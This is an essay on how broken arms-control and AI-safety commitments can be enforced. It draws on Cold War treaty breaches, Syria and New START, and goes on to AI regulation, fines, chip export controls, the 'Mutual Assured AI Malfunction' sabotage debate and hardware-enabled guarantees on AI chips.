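The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the superpowers' defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of a country, facing outwards, because an inland radar might guide interceptors. In 1983 the United States revealed that the Soviet Union was building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 800 kilometres from the nearest border. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans raised the issue that autumn in the Standing Consultative Commission, a body set up under the treaty to discuss compliance. In January 1984 the Reagan administration publicly called the radar a violation.

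The radar did breach the treaty, as the Americans said, but many of them misunderstood why the Soviets had built it. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press cutting in the CIA's files, reported that the radar was thought to be part of a planned nationwide missile defence. Its actual purpose was to close a gap in the early-warning system, and the Soviet leadership had put it inland because building in the far north would have been harder and more expensive. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) notes that a CIA report of June 1986 had reached this conclusion, but the report remained secret until 2000.

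Moscow claimed for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but Soviet officials conceded in an internal note of December 1986 that it broke the treaty. In September 1987, Soviet scientist Yevgeny Velikhov took a group of American congressmen to see the radar, and they came home with over a thousand photographs. Gorbachev then offered to halt construction for a year, but Secretary of State George Shultz insisted that the Soviets dismantle the radar.

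In July 1988 the Soviet Union offered to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar if the United States promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* in the Los Angeles Times. The United States refused to make concessions in return for compliance, and the next month it said that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the radar was gone. American officials also looked for ways to make it easier for the Soviet Union to back down. Nitze and Timbie, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, suggested letting it salvage part of its investment for other uses.

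In September 1989 Moscow agreed to demolish the radar without conditions. A month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station had been an "open violation", according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact".

A commentary in Asia Times credits steady American pressure with ending the breach. But Gorbachev already wanted what the Americans were withholding. The analyst Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), writes that Gorbachev wanted and needed a treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons, and the radar stood in the way. Velikhov's campaign for openness had also made the cover story harder to maintain. The penalty was still well chosen, because it left American restraint in place and would end as soon as the breach did.

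The United States could also safely wait six years because the Soviet Union never finished the radar. If an AI developer released an untested model, its rivals would not have that long to respond.

### The missile that ended a treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Both sides destroyed their missiles, and their right to inspect each other ended in 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. So when the United States suspected that a new Russian missile, the 9M729, violated the treaty, it had to rely on intelligence.

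American officials first raised the matter with Russia in 2013. The United States said in a statement published by The Moscow Times (2019) that it had raised the matter more than thirty times and had given Russia the dates and coordinates of the tests. Russia denied everything and alleged that American missile-defence launchers could also fire banned missiles. The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

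In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply with the INF Treaty. It suspended its own obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. This was restoration in Iklé's sense because it freed the United States to build the kind of missile Russia had built, but it did not remove Russia's missiles.

Withdrawal may even have suited Russia. Krepon admits he is guessing, but he thinks Russia's generals had always resented the treaty and wanted the missiles back. If so, the United States was threatening to end a treaty they already wanted to be rid of. The United States also had another reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and was building many missiles of this kind. Russia could therefore doubt that the threat was really about the breach.

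### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but President Obama had earlier called the use of chemical weapons a "red line", and he now threatened air strikes. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its arsenal. Syria joined the convention, and by June 2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction.

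Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it said the attack had been launched from. After another chemical attack, at Douma a year later, American, British and French forces struck three sites. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian government for Khan Shaykhun, but Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

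The threat of force in 2013 achieved more than the later strikes did. It came with a clear demand that inspectors could at least partly check, and Syria could avoid the penalty by complying. The 2017 strikes punished a single attack, and the Douma attack followed within a year. But the 2013 deal could remove only what Syria declared or inspectors found. The same problem would arise if a state promised to hand over its AI chips but kept some in a secret data centre.

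### Nuclear limits in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026, after the one extension it allowed, and neither country had withdrawn before then.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a replacement. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries weren't talking. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported the Kremlin's complaint in late September that talks should have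 begun "yesterday".

Blinova (2026) reported for Russian state media, in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, that the leaders of the United States, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. The agreement is welcome, but it doesn't limit anyone's missiles. It also leaves the United States without the threat that worked over Krasnoyarsk, because a state can't penalize a rival by holding back the next treaty if the rival doesn't expect one.

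### Whether states answer in kind

Three famous cases can't show how states usually behave. For *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman studied records of what the United States, the Soviet Union and China did to each other from 1948 to 1989. They scored events by how cooperative or hostile they were and tested whether one country's behaviour helped predict another's. They found that the countries often reciprocated, tending to meet cooperation with cooperation and hostility with hostility. But each country's policy also had considerable inertia, so a single friendly gesture could easily have little effect, which supports sustained gestures over isolated ones.

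In *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation* (1997), Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse used similar methods to study the war in Bosnia. By "bullying" they meant the opposite of reciprocity, where the target responds to hostility with cooperation. They found reciprocity in the conflict, but also that the Serbs treated the Bosnian government differently depending on how outside powers treated the Serbs. Pressure from a third party can therefore affect a conflict between two others, which matters if a group of countries is to enforce a promise between two AI rivals.

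These studies cover thousands of ordinary events, such as visits, protests and military clashes, but very few treaty breaches. One event may also precede another without causing it, for example if both countries are reacting to the same crisis. The studies are good evidence that states respond to each other, but weak evidence about which penalty will make a violator comply again.

### Muddle or cheating?

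Many breaches may not call for punishment. In *On Compliance* (1993), the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states usually mean to keep the treaties they sign. They blamed most violations on ambiguous wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change what a country does. In those cases, they thought, penalties are expensive and often fail to address the cause. They recommended openness, help with compliance and better ways to settle disputes.

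George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They suspected that states comply so often because most treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway. A deep agreement, which requires a large change in behaviour, also creates a large temptation to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement.

A small model makes the point. Suppose each of two states chooses an amount of restraint d, which benefits the other by 3d and costs itself d². With no restraint, both get 0. If both comply, each gets 3d − d², and a state that cheats while the other complies gets 3d. If each threatens to abandon the agreement for good after a breach, the lowest discount factor that deters cheating is

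(T − R)/(T − P) = d²/(3d) = d/3.

| Restraint | Each side's payoff if both comply | Lowest discount factor that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.89 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.5 |

Restraint of 1.5 is best for both states, but with a discount factor of 0.3 they can sustain only 0.9. If they sign a treaty requiring 0.9, an observer will see perfect compliance and may conclude that the treaty needs no enforcement, although better enforcement would let them agree to more restraint.

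Both sides of this debate are right about some AI promises. A company that hires its auditor two weeks late probably needs a reminder, and two governments that disagree about what counts as a test need a clearer definition. Most current commitments are shallow enough for reminders and clearer definitions. A promise to delay a model worth billions of dollars would be deep, and goodwill alone probably wouldn't sustain it. Krasnoyarsk and the INF Treaty also fit the Chayeses' account badly, because Soviet officials privately admitted that Krasnoyarsk was a breach, and Russia kept its INF missile despite years of detailed complaints.

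### What the law allows

International law limits how a state may respond when another breaks a treaty. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one party to a two-party treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. The convention defines a material breach as an unjustified rejection of the treaty or the "violation of a provision essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose".

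If a treaty has many members, the other parties can suspend or end it by unanimous agreement when one member breaches it. A party especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position, as a breach of a disarmament treaty might. A treaty against building superintelligence could easily be in that category, so one violation might allow every other party to suspend its obligations.

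Having the right to suspend a treaty doesn't make it wise to do so. *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, a paper sent by Powell, records how President Reagan's advisers argued in July 1988 over whether to declare the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach. Those in favour said that if the administration couldn't declare a breach in such a clear case, later ones would never act on a less clear one. Opponents pointed out that the United States had no response ready, and said it would look weak if it declared a material breach and then did nothing. They also argued that it could already respond in any way the treaty allowed without making the declaration. Reagan never made the declaration, and two days before leaving office he wrote in his diary that there was no time left.

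A state can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal but become lawful as a response to another state's illegal act. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in 2001. Countermeasures must

- target only the state responsible
- aim to bring it back into compliance, not to punish it
- be in proportion to the injury
- be reversible as far as possible, and stop once the state complies.

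Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must normally ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate. It may not use force or violate fundamental human rights. If it has misjudged the facts, its countermeasure is itself illegal, so it has good reason to gather more evidence first, given how many alarms can be false.

The United States used these rules in 2023, after Russia refused inspections under New START and suspended its participation in the treaty. Washington stopped sharing some of its data on missiles and launchers and said it would resume if Russia complied. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads. The response was proportionate and reversible, but Russia did not return to full compliance, and both sides ended up knowing less about each other.

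Dropping an AI safeguard in response to a breach would fit these rules poorly, because the harm can be irreversible and can fall on countries that broke no promise. The rules also apply only when a state breaches a legal obligation. The New Delhi declaration on AI isn't binding, so if a government ignored it, its rivals could respond only with acts that were already lawful, such as ending voluntary cooperation.

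### Somewhere to ask before retaliating

The Standing Consultative Commission gave the superpowers a private place to raise suspicions, and it could settle honest misunderstandings. In 1978, for example, it agreed on what counted as testing a system "in an ABM mode", a phrase the ABM Treaty had left unclear. It was much less useful in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, because the Soviet Union was lying about it.

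The United States and China now plan their own channel for AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York and left chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Five days later, at the end of a visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day but used the term "AI incidents", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports. The two countries also agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November.

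Such a channel could help most with accidents and misperceptions. If an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese network, the US government could explain this before China concluded that it was under attack. This would be especially useful if either side feared sabotage of its data centres. A government could also use the channel to show contrition directly.

The channel would not verify anything, though, so a government that had deliberately broken a promise could use it to deny the breach, much as Moscow denied its radar violation for years. The two governments' announcements also describe a channel for incidents, which they don't define, rather than a procedure for judging broken commitments. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, but that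 mistrust remains an obstacle.

Both sides also have to be willing to take each other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine calls about small incidents would help build that habit and give each government some practice in telling the other's accidents from its breaches.

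## Penalties imposed by governments, from fines to sabotage

A hotline can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can't punish a real breach. Within a country, a regulator can punish breaches while avoiding some of the problems that arise when rivals punish each other. If it fines a developer for skipping a safety test, other developers can keep running their own tests. The regulator also hears the accused and weighs the evidence, so competitors don't each have to act on their own suspicions. The law caps the fine and determines when the case is over, which makes a feud less likely.

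### Powers that exist in 2026

California's 2025 transparency act, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

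The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, though it has no special power over AI safety. A company that tells customers it tests every model but secretly skips the tests may be deceiving them. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection inquiry. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates the order.

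The federal government also reviews new models before release under Executive Order 14409, but the review is voluntary. In August, five Democratic senators complained that federal oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Opaque standards weaken deterrence because a company can't adjust its conduct to a standard it doesn't know.

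### Bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of the main frontier AI bills by early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What stands out |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Independent organizations | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
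| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Its sponsors also promise civil penalties in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

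A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals only with emergencies. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of a system it judged capable of catastrophic harm, according to *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* (Law360).

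Emergency orders suit breaches that do most of their damage at once, because a fine comes only after the damage is done. But officials would have good reason to use them on thin evidence. Suppose a week's halt costs a company $50 million, and a truly dangerous model would do $10 billion of harm that the halt would prevent. The halt is worthwhile if the model has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous. If officials halted every model with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, 99 halts in 100 would be false alarms. A quick appeal would therefore matter a great deal to developers, and throttling a model would be a cheaper first step than shutting it down.

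### Would the fines be large enough?

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion skips its tests, releases a model 30 days early and gains $200 million. If the regulator has an even chance of catching it, the fine must be at least $400 million to remove the gain. The FRONTIER Act's figure in this table comes from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *frontier act section by section* (2026), which describes the July version of the bill.

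| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for one violation lasting 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (proposed) | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion |

Only the European fine is big enough to deter a large developer. The American penalties are closer to a fee, though they still have some value because a regulator might count several violations and the bad publicity could cost the company more than the fine. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have gone further by letting the commerce secretary issue emergency orders suspending or restricting models, including those a company used only internally, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

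### How regulation can go wrong

Companies may end up writing the rules that govern them, a problem known as regulatory capture. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today. A month earlier, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups had asked in a letter to the Senate that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards.

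A regulator can also use its powers against careful companies, as the Pentagon did in February 2026 when it penalised Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its models. IFP proposes two relevant tests for new policies: they should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

SB 53 does poorly on the first test because it punishes a company for breaking its own published framework. A company that promises more has more promises it can break, so the safest framework to publish is a vague one. That may be one reason Anthropic's framework for complying with the law is so much thinner than its voluntary policy. A minimum standard for every company would reduce the advantage of promising little.

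Even a minimum standard can lower safety if it is weak and applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer moves first, and the two share the revenue.

Suppose, in a simplified example that considers only safety, that the product's revenue equals its final level of safety, each firm gets half the revenue, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds.

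| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety the specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule in the second row does harm even though it requires only 0.45 and the firms were already reaching 0.50. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.45 regardless, so it adds nothing and leaves all the work to the specialist. In the third row, neither firm can leave the work to the other, so both add more safety than they would have chosen alone, and both earn more.

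In the full model, Laufer and colleagues find that a rule backfires only if it requires no more safety than the firms would have reached without it, and that a rule applying only to the general developer never backfires. This supports applying safety rules directly to frontier developers, though the model concerns a supplier and its customer and leaves out competition between developers.

### Penalties between states

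No regulator has authority over the United States and China, so each has to penalise the other itself. This section lists the options from mildest to most severe.

| Penalty | Who can use it | How fast it works | Can it be reversed? | How the target may misread it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing benefits | Any state that has been sharing something | Days | Almost entirely | As part of some other quarrel |
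| Export controls | States that supply chips or the machines that make them | Months to years | Partly, because the target may have built its own industry by then | As an attempt to hold back its economy |
| Cyber sabotage | States with skilled hackers or agents inside the project | Hours, after long preparation | Partly, if the target has clean backups | As an ordinary fault, or as the first stage of a war |
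| Physical attack | States with aircraft or missiles in range | Hours | No | As the start of a war |

A state can withdraw a benefit only if it has provided one. Sharing some discoveries with a laggard, as Stafford and Trager propose, would also give the leader something to withhold after a breach. An incident hotline is a poor benefit to withdraw, because both sides need it most when they are accusing each other.

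Export controls are slow because the chips a state already owns keep working. Suppose a state doubles its stock of AI chips every year until a ban cuts off all new supply. Three months after the ban, it has 84 per cent of the chips it would otherwise have had, after six months 71 per cent, and after a year half. A ban imposed in response to a dangerous release would therefore do little to prevent the next one. Suspending a rival's licence to rent computing power from foreign data centres would work much faster, and the government could restore it just as quickly.

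Current American chip controls are also weak as a penalty because they were not imposed in response to a broken safety commitment. The United States introduced them in October 2022, mainly to slow China's military use of AI, and IFP wants to tighten them further to extend the American lead and gain leverage. If the controls take c points from China in every round, whatever it does, T, R and P all fall by c, and the threshold for deterrence, (T − R)/(T − P), stays the same. If a restriction applies only after a breach, only P falls. With c = 1 and the standard payoffs, this lowers the threshold from 0.5 to (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4.

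The US government could still hold a further restriction in reserve and announce in advance which breach would trigger it and what would lift it. After years of controls that had nothing to do with safety, Chinese officials might see even that as another attempt to stay ahead.

Cyber sabotage can slow a project without killing anyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that hackers could corrupt a model's training data or make chips fail more often. Training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, so the victim may never notice the attack. That helps a saboteur who only wants delay, but a state that blames bad luck won't know it is being punished for breaking a rule. If a state instead mistakes a model's accidental break-in for sabotage, an incident hotline could correct the error. Sabotage may also make a project more dangerous if it damages the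 model's safeguards but not its abilities.

A physical attack on a data centre is obvious, but its purpose may be unclear. If the data centre also serves the armed forces, its owner may think a wider attack has begun and respond before finding out whether it has. Hendrycks and colleagues say physical attacks are probably unnecessary, given what hackers can do.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the possibility of sabotage already constrains the AI race, with or without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through superintelligence must expect them to disable its project before it succeeds.

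Sabotage under MAIM is not quite retaliation, because the target need not have promised anything and the attack comes before the harm. Acting early is also MAIM's main attraction, since a threat of later punishment can't deter a state that expects its next move to be decisive, whereas sabotage could prevent that move.

The case for MAIM starts from the premise that states have a strong reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, whether or not the rival can control it. A rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone, while one that kept control might be able to overpower everyone else, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure them.

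Governments also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Frontier training takes place in huge data centres that missiles can reach. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it still would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that most AI companies have lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years.

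Hendrycks and colleagues don't want to leave this stand-off to chance. They recommend that

- states make clear how they would escalate, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes
- companies build large data centres far from cities
- inspections separate dangerous projects from ordinary AI services
- nobody fortifies data centres against attack.

The last recommendation follows the logic of the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers vulnerable so that neither would dare to start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to make inspections more attractive, because a state that can show its project is harmless has less to fear.

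### What the critics say, and the replies

Several critics doubt that MAIM would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whose objections Hendrycks and Khoja summarize, point out that a state whose project is sabotaged ends up in much the same position as if it had given the project up. This is Iklé's problem of a penalty that only restores the earlier situation. Suppose a bid for dominance takes resources worth 10 and yields a benefit worth 100 if it succeeds. If rivals stop it with probability m, the attempt is worth 100(1 − m) − 10, which is positive whenever m is below 90 per cent.

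Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend money to protect its project and might choose less risky methods. If it refused all inspections and ignored milder attacks, its intentions would be clear. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but in making it they concede that MAIM may not prevent one.

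Critics also say that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose as the trigger an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors fully autonomously. David Abecassis objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years. They also argue that a threat needn't be precise to work. Their example is that the United States has never said exactly what it would do if a rival shut down its power grid with a cyberattack, yet no rival has done so.

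The power-grid comparison helps less than it seems to, because a blackout is a single event that everyone would notice, while the automation of research is gradual. According to IFP, OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders have estimated that it will be complete by 2028. A developer could also keep a few people approving the AI's decisions and correctly say that its research was not fully autonomous. METR's staff spent weeks inside Anthropic and still couldn't measure its acceleration precisely, so a foreign intelligence service would struggle to tell when a rival had crossed this line.

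AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* raises the related objection that states can't deter projects they can't detect. A state might hide a project in a data centre that serves ordinary customers or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals would improve visibility. They are right about the first point, but the threat of attack also gives states a new reason to hide their data centres.

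Poor visibility also makes an early attack more tempting. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such a threat have sometimes started preventive wars. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a preventive war especially plausible if the leader can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals.

An example shows how the temptation arises. Suppose a state believes there is a probability p that its rival's project is a bid for dominance. The state loses 100 points if such a bid succeeds, and 20 points if it attacks, whether or not the attack works. An attack today has a 90 per cent chance of success. If the state waits until it is certain of the rival's intent, the rival will have fortified the project, and the chance of success will fall to 50 per cent.

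| | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Attack today | 20 + (0.1 × 100)p = 20 + 10p |
| Wait, and attack only if the project is a bid for dominance | (20 + 0.5 × 100)p = 70p |

Attacking today is better if p is above one third, so the state might attack a project that is probably harmless. If the project stayed as vulnerable as before, the loss from waiting would be only 30p, and waiting would always be at least as good as attacking. The recommendation against fortifying data centres is therefore central to MAIM. It is also hard to comply with, because a company that leaves its data centre open to foreign governments leaves it open to thieves too.

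Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics such as Rehman and colleagues, who warn of premature attacks, are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from racing. They argue that states would be tempted to attack early even without MAIM, and that clear warnings would at least let them start with measures milder than a missile strike. This is probably true of governments that have already decided to sabotage each other, but it is less convincing for those that haven't, because accepting MAIM means treating sabotage as normal self-defence.

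### Treaties and chips that enforce themselves

A treaty could limit this freedom to attack by setting out how members may respond to a violation and what evidence they need. The draft treaty from the If Anyone Builds It campaign would still let members use force, as a last resort, to disable a project that was about to create superintelligence.

Hardware could enforce some rules with much less violence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips, each with a second processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In one kind of agreement, the second processor only verifies what the chip has done, and governments decide how to respond. In another, it stops the chip from doing work that the agreed rules forbid. The device could disable itself if someone tampered with it.

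Each side would worry that the other had built in a secret way to control its chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc make its own version of the second processor, and that every device contain both and lock if their outputs didn't match. This might raise the cost of the security features from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. It would also make false alarms more common, because a fault in either processor could lock the device.

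How much a false alarm matters depends on what follows it.

| Means of enforcement | What a false alarm would do | Could states undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that only report on their work | Cast suspicion on the operator while the chips keep running | Yes, if an inspection clears the operator |
| Chips that refuse forbidden work | Block a permitted training run | Yes, by correcting the error and starting again |
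| Chips that disable themselves after tampering | Put individual chips out of use | Perhaps only by replacing them |
| A joint off-switch | Shut down every chip it controls | Yes, but not the harm to anyone who depended on the chips |
| A right to attack a forbidden project | Destroy a data centre and perhaps kill its staff | No |

If one chip in 10,000 wrongly disabled itself each year, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose about ten a year, a minor expense. But one false alarm in a joint off-switch could stop all 100,000 at once, including chips that hospitals or power companies relied on. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as a way to make MAIM more stable, but such a switch would also need a procedure for turning the chips back on.

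Enforcement hardware works only on chips that contain it, so states would also have to register existing AI chips, oversee the factories and look for secret stockpiles. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of perhaps one new device in 1,000. If a state had secretly altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of catching at least one. For 5,000 altered devices, the chance would exceed 99 per cent. A state that wanted only to steal a powerful model might need just one altered device, which the sample would have a one in 1,000 chance of finding.

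Governments would need penalties even if they were good at detecting violations. Aarne and Petrie assume that states can use some form of retaliation to deter tampering they can detect, so a government that found an altered chip would still have to decide how to respond.
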